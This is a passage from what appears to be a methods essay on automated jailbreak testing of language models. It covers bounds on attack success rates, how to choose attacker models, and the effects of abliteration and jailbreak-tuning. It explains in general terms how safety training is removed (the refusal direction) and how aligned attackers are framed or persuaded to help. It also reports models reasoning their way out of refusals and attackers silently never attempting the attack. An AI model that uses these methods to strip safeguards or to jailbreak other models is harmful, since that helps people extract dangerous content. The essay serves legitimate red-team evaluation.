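If all three lost turns would have failed, Gemini's score stays at 1 of 5, or 20%. If one lost turn in each of the two conversations would have succeeded, it rises to 3 of 5, or 60%. Claude's 2 of 5 lies between these bounds, so the experiment can't show whether Claude or Gemini is more robust. GPT-5.2 scored 1 of 5 with no refusals, so Gemini could at best have matched it.

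The same calculation works for any test. Let N be the number of goals and S the number of recorded successes. Let D be the number of doubtful successes, in which the attacker had softened the goal, and L the number of unbroken goals on which the attacker lost at least one turn. Then

lower bound = (S − D) / N,

upper bound = (S + L) / N.

Suppose a test has 50 goals and the judge records 12 successes, an ASR of 24%. Labelling shows that 3 of the successes are doubtful and that the attacker lost turns on 8 of the 38 unbroken goals. Removing the doubtful successes gives a lower bound of 9 out of 50, or 18%. Adding the 8 goals with lost turns to the original 12 successes gives an upper bound of 20 out of 50, or 40%. The upper bound includes the doubtful successes because a valid attack on those goals might have worked. If another target's lower bound is above 40%, the lost turns can't have reversed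 the order of the two targets.

The upper bound is probably far too high for ADVERSA. Owiredu-Ashley writes that the attacker lost three of Gemini's "10 possible attack turns" to refusals, which would be 30%. But the paper also reports an average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations, or 41 rounds in total. One conversation ended with a jailbreak in the first round, so the other four must have run for all ten. The attacker therefore lost 3 of 41 rounds, about 7%, and its refusals didn't cut any conversation short.

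The timing of the refusals also matters. All four jailbreaks in the experiment came in the first or second round, and at least 85 attacks in later rounds all failed. If the three refusals also came in later rounds, Gemini would most likely still have scored 1 of 5 without them. The bounds remain correct, but 60% is less plausible than 20%.

With so few conversations, chance adds more uncertainty than the refusals do. A result of 1 out of 5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 62% even if the attacker never refuses. Testing more goals would narrow that interval but not the bounds that account for turns lost to refusals, because an attacker that refuses 7% of the time would still do so in a larger test. The two kinds of uncertainty should therefore appear separately in the results.

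In long conversations, the bounds can become too wide to be useful. If an attacker loses 10% of its turns at random, about 65% of its ten-turn conversations will contain at least one lost turn, and the upper bound will be high however robust the target is. It is better to replace lost turns during the test by querying the attacker again whenever it refuses or produces something unusable, without counting the failed output towards the limit. In ADVERSA, this might have taken only three extra requests to the attacker. The retry rule has to be the same for every target, and the failed output should stay out of the attacker's context because it could prompt another refusal.

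The software also needs a limit on how many times it asks, because some attackers will always refuse some goals. After five refusals, for example, it could pass the turn to a second attacker. If that one also refuses, the evaluator should list the goal as untested against this target and keep it in the upper bound. Dropping such goals from the total would hide those the attackers were most likely to refuse, which may matter most for safety.

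## Choosing an attacker that will play the role

An evaluator who starts with an attacker model that readily plays the role has to replace fewer lost turns. Attacker models differ in how readily they do this, how skilled they are, and who can use them.

### Older models with light safety training

The easiest choice is an old open-weight model that never had much safety training, such as Mixtral 8x7B from December 2023. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) still used it in October 2026 for all four attack methods it compared, even against the much newer Claude Haiku 5.5. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a Capital One study, chose Mixtral because analyses from 2024 had found it better than other attackers. One of these analyses, the PAIR paper, compared it with Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5.

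Such models rarely refuse, cost little to run and never change, so anyone can repeat the test. They can also attack effectively when given good instructions. Zymet and colleagues gave Mixtral a harmful request and some known tactics to combine. Against Llama 3 70B, 8.8% of 10,000 attempts succeeded when their software picked the tactics at random, compared with 45.0% when it learned from earlier successes which combinations to pick.

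The drawback is lack of skill. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the best method in Tan and colleagues' study succeeded on 19% of requests with ten queries and 31% with forty. They didn't test a stronger attacker, which might have done much better, but they did test a weaker one, Vicuna-13B, against Qwen2.5 7B. JSB, their own method, uses detailed feedback from a judge to determine the attacker's next strategy, while AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies and reuses them.

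| Method | ASR with Mixtral 8x7B | ASR with Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% | 37% |
| TAP | 76% | 32% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 45% | 25% |
| JSB | 86% | 78% |

TAP beats PAIR by 19 points with Mixtral as the attacker but loses by five with Vicuna. With 100 requests, the five-point loss could be chance, but the disappearance of the 19-point lead probably isn't. JSB's lead over its best rival grows from 10 points to 41. Tan and colleagues conclude that JSB depends less on the attacker, which is plausible because its software chooses the strategy, but they tested only two old attackers and one target. Giving every method the same attacker doesn't make a comparison neutral, because the choice of attacker still affects the size of the winner's lead.

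### Aligned models told that the work is authorised

A current commercial model is far more capable, and the simplest way to get its help is to tell it that the work is authorised testing. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to run a version of TAP against AI agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (June 2026). Their instructions described the task as a defensive assessment in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).

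The attackers refused in several ways. Some plain refusals broke the required format and stalled the search. In other cases, the attacker kept to the format but wrote a refusal in place of the attack. Attackers also produced what the researchers call self-disclosing injections, which warned the target not to trust the instructions that followed.

Without countermeasures, 37% of GPT-5-mini's outcomes were empty and another 10% contained refusal text. The researchers then added the defensive framing and told the evaluator model to give the lowest score whenever the target refused. Empty outcomes fell to 2%, but refusal text rose to 21%. The combined share fell from about 47% to 23%, but most of what remained was refusal text, which software can mistake for an attack. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The percentages also describe how searches ended when they found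 no working attack, so they don't give v, the share of attempts that are valid.

GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5-mini and was the better attacker. Switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 raised the success rate against the small model Qwen3-4B from 36.6% to 44.6% when each attack had to work on only one task, and from 10.7% to 45.2% when it had to work across many. Hofer and colleagues attribute the increase to GPT-5's greater capability, but fewer refusals may explain part of it.

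The same framing may work less well in a jailbreak test. These attackers had to make an agent send an email or move money, and an attacker is more likely to refuse a request about weapons. An evaluator should count the attacker's refusals separately for each topic, as well as for each version of the attacker.

Developers also use aligned models in this role. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes multi-turn tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 plays a harmful user. Policy experts write the user's persona, objectives and tactics in advance, which should reduce drift. The description doesn't include how often Opus 4.6 refused the role or softened it.

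### Frontier models persuaded to help

An evaluator can sometimes persuade a model that declines authorised work to take part, as Kritz and colleagues did with their attackers, in effect jailbreaking the attacker first. This lets evaluators use some of the strongest models without training or special hardware, but the results are hard to reproduce. If the provider updates the attacker, the persuasion may stop working, and the lower success rate could look like an improvement in the target. Publishing the persuasive text would give everyone a working jailbreak, but others cannot repeat the test without it.

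The model that answers may not be the one the evaluator chose. When a safety classifier blocks certain requests to Claude Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In one coding test that Anthropic reports, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 was the target in that test, not the attacker, but an evaluator who asked it to write attacks on software might trigger the same classifiers and get mostly Opus 4.8's attacks. Evaluators should log which model wrote each message, if the provider reveals it.

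### Helpful-only models

Developers have a better option, a helpful-only model, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Anthropic had a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) run simulated social media influence campaigns in two scenarios. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused to take part. The contrast shows how much more willing a developer can make a model without giving up capability, although the task wasn't jailbreaking.

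Anthropic also uses a helpful-only model as an attacker. In its "rewind-attacker" test, the model plays a human red-teamer who wants help with a cyberattack. It gets 400 calls to the target, is told when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automated check then verifies whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. When Anthropic changed the tasks and the software, it reran the test on the older models, which keeps the comparison fair. But the system card describes the attacker only as "a helpful-only language model", so readers can't tell how capable it was.

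OpenAI used an internal helpful-only model as the attacker in the experiments that led to *GPT-Red*. With the same number of queries, this attacker succeeded more often when it refined its attacks one after another than when it made independent attempts. Defenders that OpenAI trained against it were less robust than defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning. A helpful-only model will play the attacker, but it lacks the skill that comes from training to attack.

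### Unlocked open-weight models

Outsiders can come close to a helpful-only model by unlocking an open-weight one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, ran its unlocked Qwen attackers on local hardware and states that their refusals never affected the measurement. This is probably nearly true, but unlocking doesn't always remove every refusal, so evaluators should still count them.

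A local attacker keeps working after a provider withdraws or changes its models. It costs little per message, but the target's messages still cost money. Franco ran PAP and TAP against Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests each, but abandoned PAIR because of the cost.

The main temptation when choosing an attacker is to upgrade to a newer model. When Franco moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and also switched to the newer Qwen attacker, PAP's success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while TAP's rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help all methods about equally, so the attacker is unlikely to explain an eighteenfold rise in PAP alone. Hofer and colleagues' results cast doubt on this argument, because their stronger attacker helped far more with attacks that had to work on many tasks than with attacks on a single task. The new attacker could therefore explain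 more of PAP's rise than Franco allows.

### Models trained to attack

Training can produce the strongest attackers, as OpenAI found with GPT-Red and Feng and colleagues found with much smaller models. Training doesn't require an unlocked model. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) started from an ordinary safety-trained model and improved its attacks, even on kinds of goals it had not seen in training. Training can also discourage softening. *CHASE* (2026) uses a reward that penalises the attacker for drifting from the assigned goal.

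Training an attacker takes computing power and many queries to a target, and the attacker may learn the weaknesses of particular models. Shade, an attacker from the security company Gray Swan, trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. For its coding test, Anthropic ran Shade unchanged on the same scenarios against newer models. Shade's prompt injections succeeded in 9.77% of the cases where Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1, and in none of the 369 where Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be more robust, but Shade may also have specialised in older models, or the attacks that got past the classifiers may have been the weaker ones.

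### Why developers and outsiders get different results

According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI keeps the attacker model internal so that malicious users can't get its skills. This means outside evaluators can't use it either. Some outsiders do get more access to other models than the public does. Anthropic, for example, gives external evaluators versions of its models with safety training, without it, or both, but it now requires them to leave its blocking classifiers on.

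Suppose a developer's helpful-only attacker always takes part (v = 1) and 5% of its attacks succeed against some target. Its ASR over ten attempts is 40%. An outsider's aligned attacker writes valid attacks half the time, and 3% of those succeed, so its ASR over ten attempts is 14%. Even if both report their results honestly, the target would look almost three times as vulnerable in the developer's report.

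Published results for Fable 5.1 differ by about as much. In Anthropic's multi-turn child-safety tests, with Opus 4.6 as the simulated user and no production safeguards, the model behaved inappropriately at some point in 16% of conversations. Franco's unlocked Qwen attacker succeeded in 5.0% of its attempts in the same category. The attacker is only one possible reason for the difference, because the two tests also used different goals and definitions of failure. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by also running a public open-weight attacker and publishing the settings so that outsiders can copy them.

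When attackers with different access find the same weakness, the finding is more convincing. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the new model was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that make a harmful request seem legitimate. This fits the rise in PAP's success rate in Franco's study and makes it less likely that the change of attacker explains the whole rise.

### Matching the attacker to the test

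Whichever attacker they choose, evaluators should publish its exact version, the dates of the test, the number of attempts and the share of lost turns for each target. The table lists the additional details to publish for each attacker. Evaluators need to describe the framing and persuasion only in general terms.

| Aim | Access and budget | Attacker | What else to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case test of one's own model | Developer, large budget | A helpful-only model and a model trained to attack | The attacker's general capability, its training targets, whether its attacks also trained the target, and which safeguards were on |
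| Worst-case test of another company's model | Public access, large budget | An open-weight model trained against the target | The starting model, training method and number of training queries, and proof that the training worked |
| Worst-case test of another company's model | Public access, modest budget | The strongest unlocked model the evaluator can run | Who unlocked it and how, and its exam score afterwards |
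| Comparison of several targets or versions | Any | One unlocked model for all of them | Any change of attacker or loop judge, with older targets rerun after it |
| A first look without one's own hardware | Paid access to commercial models | An aligned model told that the work is authorised | The kind of framing, refusals by topic, and any switch to a fallback model |
| A search for weaknesses that other attackers missed | Paid access and an expert red-teamer | A frontier model persuaded to help | The kind of persuasion, how often it worked, and whether other researchers can request the text |
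| Comparison with older papers | Small budget | Mixtral or Vicuna, plus one current attacker | Results for each attacker separately |
| Robustness to people who only have a commercial chatbot | Public access | That chatbot with its safety training intact | That its refusals count as part of the result |

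## What removing safety training does to an attacker

Evaluators remove an attacker's safety training to raise v, the share of its attempts that are valid attacks. They usually assume that this doesn't change s, the chance that a valid attack succeeds. Experiments don't fully support that assumption. Some models became much better attackers after their safety training was removed, and others became worse. The standard test, which counts how often the modified model still refuses harmful requests, gave little indication of which had happened.

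### Two ways to unlock a model

Abliteration removes most of a model's refusals by editing its weights, without any training. While a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Harmful requests shift these numbers in a characteristic way, known as the refusal direction, and the model normally then refuses. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) explains that researchers can find this direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer shift its activations in this direction, which in theory leaves its other abilities unchanged.

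Fine-tuning on harmful examples uses ordinary training methods to make a model imitate sample answers to harmful requests. Besides refusing less, the model also picks up the length, tone and format of the examples and can lose skills that the examples don't use.

Abliteration rarely removes every refusal. One proposed reason is that refusal spans several dimensions, so some of it survives when researchers remove a single direction. The amount that survives varies widely between models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) applied abliteration and close variants of it to four newer open models and their predecessors. The newer OLMo model kept 36.9 percentage points more of its refusals than its predecessor, the newer Qwen model 10.7 more and the newer Gemma model 4.7 more, while the newer Mistral Small kept 1.2 fewer. The average difference is 12.8 points, but its 95% confidence interval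 runs from about −14 to +39. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method will work as well on a new model as it did on that model's predecessor.

Franco switched to a newer abliterated Qwen attacker between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 rounds. If the newer attacker kept more of its refusals than the older one, the success rates against Fable 5.1 are slightly too low, and the real rise from Fable 5 is slightly larger than the measured one.

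### Six models unlocked both ways

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares two methods of removing safety training, abliteration and jailbreak-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning is fine-tuning in which the harmful examples also contain jailbreak instructions. Halloran applied each method separately to three instruction-tuned models and a reasoning counterpart of each. The six original models and 12 modified versions then used AutoDAN-Turbo to attack Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B on 200 HarmBench goals, with up to 20 attempts per goal.

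The table shows how often each version refused direct harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and its ASR averaged over the two targets.

| Model | Refusals: original | Refusals: abliterated | Refusals: jailbreak-tuned | ASR: original | ASR: abliterated | ASR: jailbreak-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99% | 39% | 25% | 45% | 68% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 10% | 25% | 61% | 65% | 61% |
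| Qwen2.5 14B | 81% | 22% | 51% | 46% | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81% | 71% | 35% | 71% | 83% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45% | 26% | 22% | 64% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39% | 27% | 29% | 52% | 63% | 55% |

Abliteration raised the ASR in all 12 pairings of model and target, by 3 to 29 points and by 11 on average. The smallest gains are within sampling error, but if abliteration had no effect, all six models would improve against a given target only about once in 64 experiments. Jailbreak-tuning had less consistent effects, ranging from a 29-point drop in ASR to a 41-point rise. It lowered the ASR in six of the 12 pairings, although in one of them by only 0.2 points.

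The absolute success rates are less reliable than the differences between versions of a model. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored every reply, and a goal counted as broken if any of its 20 scores passed a threshold. If the scorer wrongly passed 5% of harmless replies, 64% of goals (1 − 0.95^20) would count as broken even if the target never gave a harmful reply. Many of the rates in the table are close to 64%, and Halloran did not use a second judge to rule out this kind of error. Using the same scorer for all versions of each model partly protects the comparison between them, but an attacker whose messages draw longer or stranger replies could still trigger more false positives.

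### Refusal rates don't predict attack strength

The best attacker in the study was the abliterated reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, which succeeded on 77.5% of goals against Llama and 88.5% against Qwen3 4B. It still refused 70.6% of the StrongREJECT requests. The worst was the jailbreak-tuned reasoning version of Llama, which refused only 21.7% of those requests but succeeded on just 35% of goals against either target. Across all 18 attackers, the correlation between refusal rate and average attack success rate was only 0.08.

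The drop in an attacker's refusal rate is also a poor guide to how much unlocking raises its attack success rate (ASR). Abliteration cut the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 88 points but raised its ASR by only 3 points against one target and 5 against the other. For the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, it cut the refusal rate by only 11 points but raised the ASR by 10 and 13 points, respectively.

One reason is that StrongREJECT measures how often a model refuses to supply harmful content itself, while an attacker is asked to write a message to another model. A model can refuse the first task and agree to the second. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of the direct requests, yet it reached an ASR of about 61% as an attacker. Unless most of those successes are scoring errors, it must have played the attacker fairly often.

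The other reason is that a willing attacker may have no skill. Halloran concludes that a lower refusal rate is necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability. The results fit well with the claim that it isn't sufficient, but not with the claim that it's necessary, at least if the refusal rate comes from direct requests, because the most successful attacker refused most of them.

### Side effects on other abilities

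Jailbreak-tuning made most of the models much worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions about things like length and format, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.9 to 30.9, and four of the other five models lost between 27 and 42 points. Abliteration never changed the score by more than 3 points, and the largest change was an improvement.

The damage may come less from the harmful examples than from the rest of the training data. Halloran mixed a small number of harmful examples into a much larger set of book passages, which the model learned to continue. Training a model to continue such passages could well make it worse at following instructions. Panfilov and colleagues also used fine-tuning to remove safety training from their 22 attackers, but they used more harmful examples and added ordinary instruction-following data. Their models lost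 an average of 7 points, and at most 18, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Scores on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark used for their capability curve, changed by at most 4 points in either direction.

Halloran's figures don't support poorer instruction-following as the explanation for the weaker attacks. The jailbreak-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 49 points on IFEval but attacked as well as before. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B lost less than a point, yet its ASR fell by 18 points against one target and 29 against the other. Qwen2.5 14B lost half its IFEval score, and its ASR against Qwen3 4B rose by 41 points. IFEval is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model's attacks directly.

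Jailbreak-tuning can also make a model worse at reporting what was said, which may matter more in long conversations. Halloran had the models summarise transcripts of council meetings and counted the summaries that contradicted the transcript or added to it. After jailbreak-tuning, the share of such summaries rose from 55% to 97% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by an average of 41 points across the six models. Abliteration lowered the average share slightly. An attacker has to read the target's replies correctly to build on them, so a model that misreports a dialogue may do badly at a method like Crescendo even if it writes good single messages.

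#### Answering the question instead of attacking

Panfilov and colleagues found that their unlocked attackers often answered the harmful question in their instructions instead of trying to get the target to answer it. This makes sense, because the fine-tuning had taught the models to give harmful answers to harmful requests, and the attacker's instructions contain such a request. Neither an exam nor a refusal count would show this side effect. Panfilov and colleagues countered it by adding the ordinary instruction-following examples.

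This kind of repair also needs checking. Halloran trained the abliterated models further on harmless instruction data, hoping to make them safer. Every model started refusing some requests again, and the ASR fell by more than a third on average. Two of the reasoning models became worse attackers than their originals. Panfilov and colleagues unlocked their models by a different method, so those models may not have been affected in the same way. But an evaluator who trains an unlocked attacker further can't rely on tests run before that training.

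Unlocking is especially likely to damage small models. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters were hard to unlock and often produced incoherent or repetitive text afterwards. The researchers counted a message in the wrong format as a failed attempt, reasoning that the attacker was incapable of writing a correctly formatted one. Some of these failures may result from damage caused by unlocking, which would make the capability curve look a little steeper than it is.

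#### Changes in judgement

Even abliteration changes more than refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and an abliterated version of each predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks. The task gives a model nothing to refuse, and the unmodified models never refused, so any difference must be a side effect. On the same evidence, the abliterated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words expressing doubt when they criticised their own decisions. Stated confidence went down slightly in Gemma and up in Qwen, so the side effects of abliteration can't be predicted from one model to the next.

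Stock-picking is very different from jailbreaking, and all the abliterated models came from one publisher. But an attacker also makes decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a reply has achieved the goal and whether an approach is worth pursuing. If abliteration makes the attacker more optimistic, it may stop too early. This risk is greater when the attacker also serves as the judge in the loop, as in the study by Panfilov and colleagues.

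One result suggests that removing safety training doesn't always make an attacker a lenient judge. For the TAP attacks on Fable 5.1, Franco let the abliterated Qwen attacker score the target's replies during the search. A panel of five other models then reviewed the apparent successes and confirmed 93.8% of them. In the same kind of attack on Fable 5, with an ordinary Qwen model as the loop judge, the panel confirmed 59.9%. The comparison is rough because the targets differed, but the abliterated judge wasn't lenient. It may have been too strict. The panel reviewed only the replies that the loop judge had flagged, so any real jailbreaks that judge overlooked are missing from the final score.

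### Unlocked attackers against GPT-4.1

A Microsoft study found much less favourable results for unlocking. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a reinforcement learning method for training attackers, and compares the trained attackers with the original models and several unlocked ones. The table shows each attacker's ASR against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench's standard behaviours.

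| Attacker | One message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to attack | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, unlocked | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, original | 0.5% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained to attack | 71.0% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 14.0% | 13.5% |
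| Gemma 3 12B, unlocked | 9.5% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o, unlocked | 6.5% | 11.5% |

Over several turns, the abliterated Llama reached 13.5% and the trained Qwen2.5 7B reached 84.5%, but most of that gap comes from training. The original Qwen2.5 7B already reached 37.0%, so training added 47.5 points. The remaining 23.5 points separate the abliterated Llama from the unmodified Qwen. The study has no results for an unmodified Llama, so it can't show whether abliteration made Llama a better attacker, a worse one or neither. The same goes for Gemma and GPT-4o.

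Qwen2.5 14B is the only model with results for both an original and an unlocked version. The unlocked version was a slightly weaker attacker, with a success rate of 55% against 60% over several turns. With 200 goals, that difference is about one standard error, but the unlocked version also did worse with a single message, and in both settings on a second set of goals from AdvBench. Unlocking didn't help this model and may have hurt it a little. These results don't directly show how abliteration affects an attacker, because the researchers unlocked the model with GRP-Obliteration, which uses reinforcement learning.

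Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that removing refusals is necessary but not sufficient for training an attacker. If this means a separate step to remove them, their own results contradict the claim that it is necessary. They trained their attackers from ordinary safety-trained models, and the original Qwen2.5 14B reached 60% without such a step. It is more accurate to say that a model must not refuse to attack, and that some safety-trained models already comply.

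The trained attackers had an advantage over the rest because they had practised against GPT-4.1 itself. This probably explains only part of their lead, because the trained 14B model also succeeded on 82% to 88.5% of goals against three smaller models that it had never trained against. A drawback of the training was that when the researchers sampled eight attacks per goal from a trained attacker, nearly all of them used the same sort of fictional framing. An unlocked model with a lower success rate might therefore find weaknesses that a trained attacker misses, but the study didn't test this.

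### Why the studies disagree

Halloran found that abliteration improved the attacker every time, but in the Microsoft study, the only unlocked model with a baseline did no better than that baseline. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how often the original model refused to act as the attacker.

Suppose unlocking raises v, the share of attempts that are valid attacks, to 1, but also does some damage, so that s, the chance that a valid attack succeeds, falls from 0.10 to 0.085. If the original model already wrote valid attacks 90% of the time, unlocking lowers its chance of success per attempt from 0.090 to 0.085. Over ten independent attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) drops from 61% to 59%. If the original model wrote valid attacks only 10% of the time, unlocking raises its chance per attempt from 0.010 to 0.085, and the ASR over ten attempts rises from 10% to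 59%. Unlocking helps only if v grows by a larger factor than s shrinks.

Qwen2.5 14B seems to belong to the first case. It almost never refused the attacker's role in Liu and colleagues' self-play experiments, so unlocking had few refusals to remove. Bullwinkel and colleagues print an attack that shows the original model's real weakness. The model agreed at once, but it began its message by saying it had crafted a prompt for the target, then restated the harmful goal within a thin story. The target, GPT-4.1, refused, and unlocking can't correct this kind of mistake in how the attacker writes its message.

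Qwen3.5 9B belongs to the second case. In a typical transcript, the original model reasoned at length about its instructions, concluded that they conflicted with its safety rules and refused. The software sent the refusal to GPT-4.1 as if it were an attack, and GPT-4.1 replied with thanks for the concern. The original model's ASR of 0.5% therefore reflects almost entirely how often it refused. *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks that combine text and images, found the same problem in larger models. GPT-5 refused to plan an attack in all 320 cases, and both GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had success rates near zero. Unlocking could make models like these far more successful attackers, but outsiders can't abliterate GPT-5 or Claude because they don't have the weights.

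The original Qwen3 4B may have refused the attacker's role much more often than the original Llama 3.1 8B, which would explain why Qwen's gain was large and Llama's was small. Halloran didn't measure how often the original models refused, so this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

The attack software also affects how often an attacker succeeds. AutoDAN-Turbo's store of earlier strategies can compensate for an attacker model that generates few strategies of its own. In the Microsoft study, the unlocked GPT-4o succeeded on 11.5% of goals in the standard multi-turn set-up and on 35.5% when it followed Crescendo's procedure, so testing it only in the standard set-up would have greatly understated its ability as an attacker.

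The lower percentages in the Microsoft study don't mean that its unlocked attackers were worse. In Halloran's study, an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 64.9% of goals against the original model, but it had up to 20 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent and all goals equally hard, it would have succeeded on about 5% of attempts. In the Microsoft study, an abliterated Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 14.0% of goals against GPT-4.1 with one message. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would succeed on 95% of goals. Real attempts aren't independent, and the two studies used different judges, so the calculation shows only that 65% and 14% aren't comparable.

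### What to check before using an unlocked attacker

An unlocked model needs to pass four checks, all run with the instructions, attack software and kinds of goals that the main experiment will use. The first is whether the model refuses to act as an attacker. The evaluator should count refusals while the model writes attacks on every topic in the test. A low refusal rate on direct harmful requests, the measure Panfilov and colleagues used, isn't enough to pass. A high rate doesn't disqualify a model either, since Halloran's best attacker had one.

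This count has to include cases where the attacker refuses without saying so. When *ATTCK-R* used Llama 3.3 70B as an attacker, the model sometimes filled in every required field correctly but exchanged many messages with the target without once attempting a jailbreak. Better instructions reduced this but didn't make the model usable for the full benchmark, and the researchers settled on using only Qwen3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that reasoning models used as attackers often recognise the adversarial task and begin to censor themselves in their private notes, before anything shows in the message.

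For the second check, on instruction-following, the most useful figures are the share of outputs that the attack software can parse and the share that obey the method's rules, such as keeping the plan secret or building on the last reply. General scores like IFEval can indicate damage, but the attack results in Halloran's study didn't follow them. An attacker meant for long conversations should also summarise a few of the target's replies, so the evaluator can check whether it reads them correctly.

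The third check is whether the attacker model stays in its role. The main danger with unlocked models is that they answer the harmful question themselves. This failure needs its own label, because the earlier labels for refusal, drift and softening don't cover it. It wastes a turn, since the message requests nothing from the target. It could also produce a false success if the target comments on the attacker's text and the judge attributes the harmful content to the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues encountered the same failure while training multi-turn attackers. They gave no reward to messages containing code blocks, headings or numbered lists, which usually meant that the attacker was writing the answer. Searching for these features is an easy first filter, but a person should read the flagged messages.

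Evaluators also need to check that the attacker still pursues the assigned goal, and the target's refusals are a bad way to measure this. When Feng and colleagues rewarded an attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask entirely harmless questions, so the target never refused and no attack succeeded.

The fourth check is to compare the unlocked attacker with the unmodified original on the same target and goals. Without this comparison, an evaluator who gets a low ASR can't tell whether the model was always a poor attacker or whether unlocking damaged it. Such comparisons are rare. Franco doesn't report one for either Qwen attacker, and the Microsoft study reports one for only one model.

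The two versions must differ only in their weights, which is hard to ensure. The abliterated Gemma model that Fafuła downloaded came with an outdated chat template, the file that determines how software arranges instructions for the model. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard the run and repeat it with the original model's template. In an earlier pilot, the two versions' weights had been compressed by different tools. The pilot's main finding, that abliteration removes doubt, partly reversed when Fafuła repeated the test with uncompressed weights. An evaluator can avoid such faults by using the same precision for both versions and comparing the exact text that each one receives.

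Twenty goals are usually enough to show a large difference, such as the one in the example above, where the original succeeds on 10% of goals and the unlocked version on 59%. Confirming a five-point difference like the one for Qwen2.5 14B would take about 800 goals per version, or somewhat fewer if the evaluator compares the results goal by goal, but few evaluators need that precision. If the original rarely refuses the attacker role and scores about as well as the unlocked version, it is the better choice, because it has no side effects from unlocking and other researchers can download exactly the same model from its developer.

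## Testing whether attacker and target from the same family bias the result

Comparisons of jailbreak robustness often include a target from the attacker's model family. An evaluator who uses a Qwen attacker to compare a Qwen target with a Llama target needs to know whether the shared family affects the Qwen target's score. The Qwen target will look less robust than it is if the shared family makes attacks more successful, and more robust if it makes them less successful.

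### Four ways for two models to be related

Two models can be related in several ways, and each could affect a test differently:

- The same model plays both roles. The attacker and the target have identical weights and differ only in their instructions.
- The models are different versions or sizes from one developer, such as Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 4B. They often share training data and methods.
- One model learned from the other's outputs, which is called distillation, or both learned from the same data.
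- The attacker and the target trained against each other, so each has adapted to the other's habits.

You can't always tell from a model's name which other models it is related to. In Halloran's study, the reasoning counterpart of Llama 3.1 8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, so it is related to both Meta's and DeepSeek's models. An abliterated copy of the target is nearly the same model, even if it is published under a different name.

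### Two meanings of "self-jailbreaking"

Some researchers call it self-jailbreaking when one model is both attacker and target. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as an aligned model guiding its own compromise, without a separate attacker model.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) uses the same word for something that involves no attacker. A user makes a harmful request in plain words, and a reasoning model reasons its way out of refusing. For example, when asked how to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

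This second kind of self-jailbreaking can inflate a target's ASR. Yong and Bach sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to models before and after extra training in mathematical or coding reasoning. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. In 20% to 60% of those later harmful answers, the model had reasoned its way out of refusing. Almost any attacker would get a high ASR against such a target, even if its messages added nothing. An evaluator can check for this by sending the bare requests first and publishing the result next to the ASR.

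### Reasons to expect an advantage or a handicap

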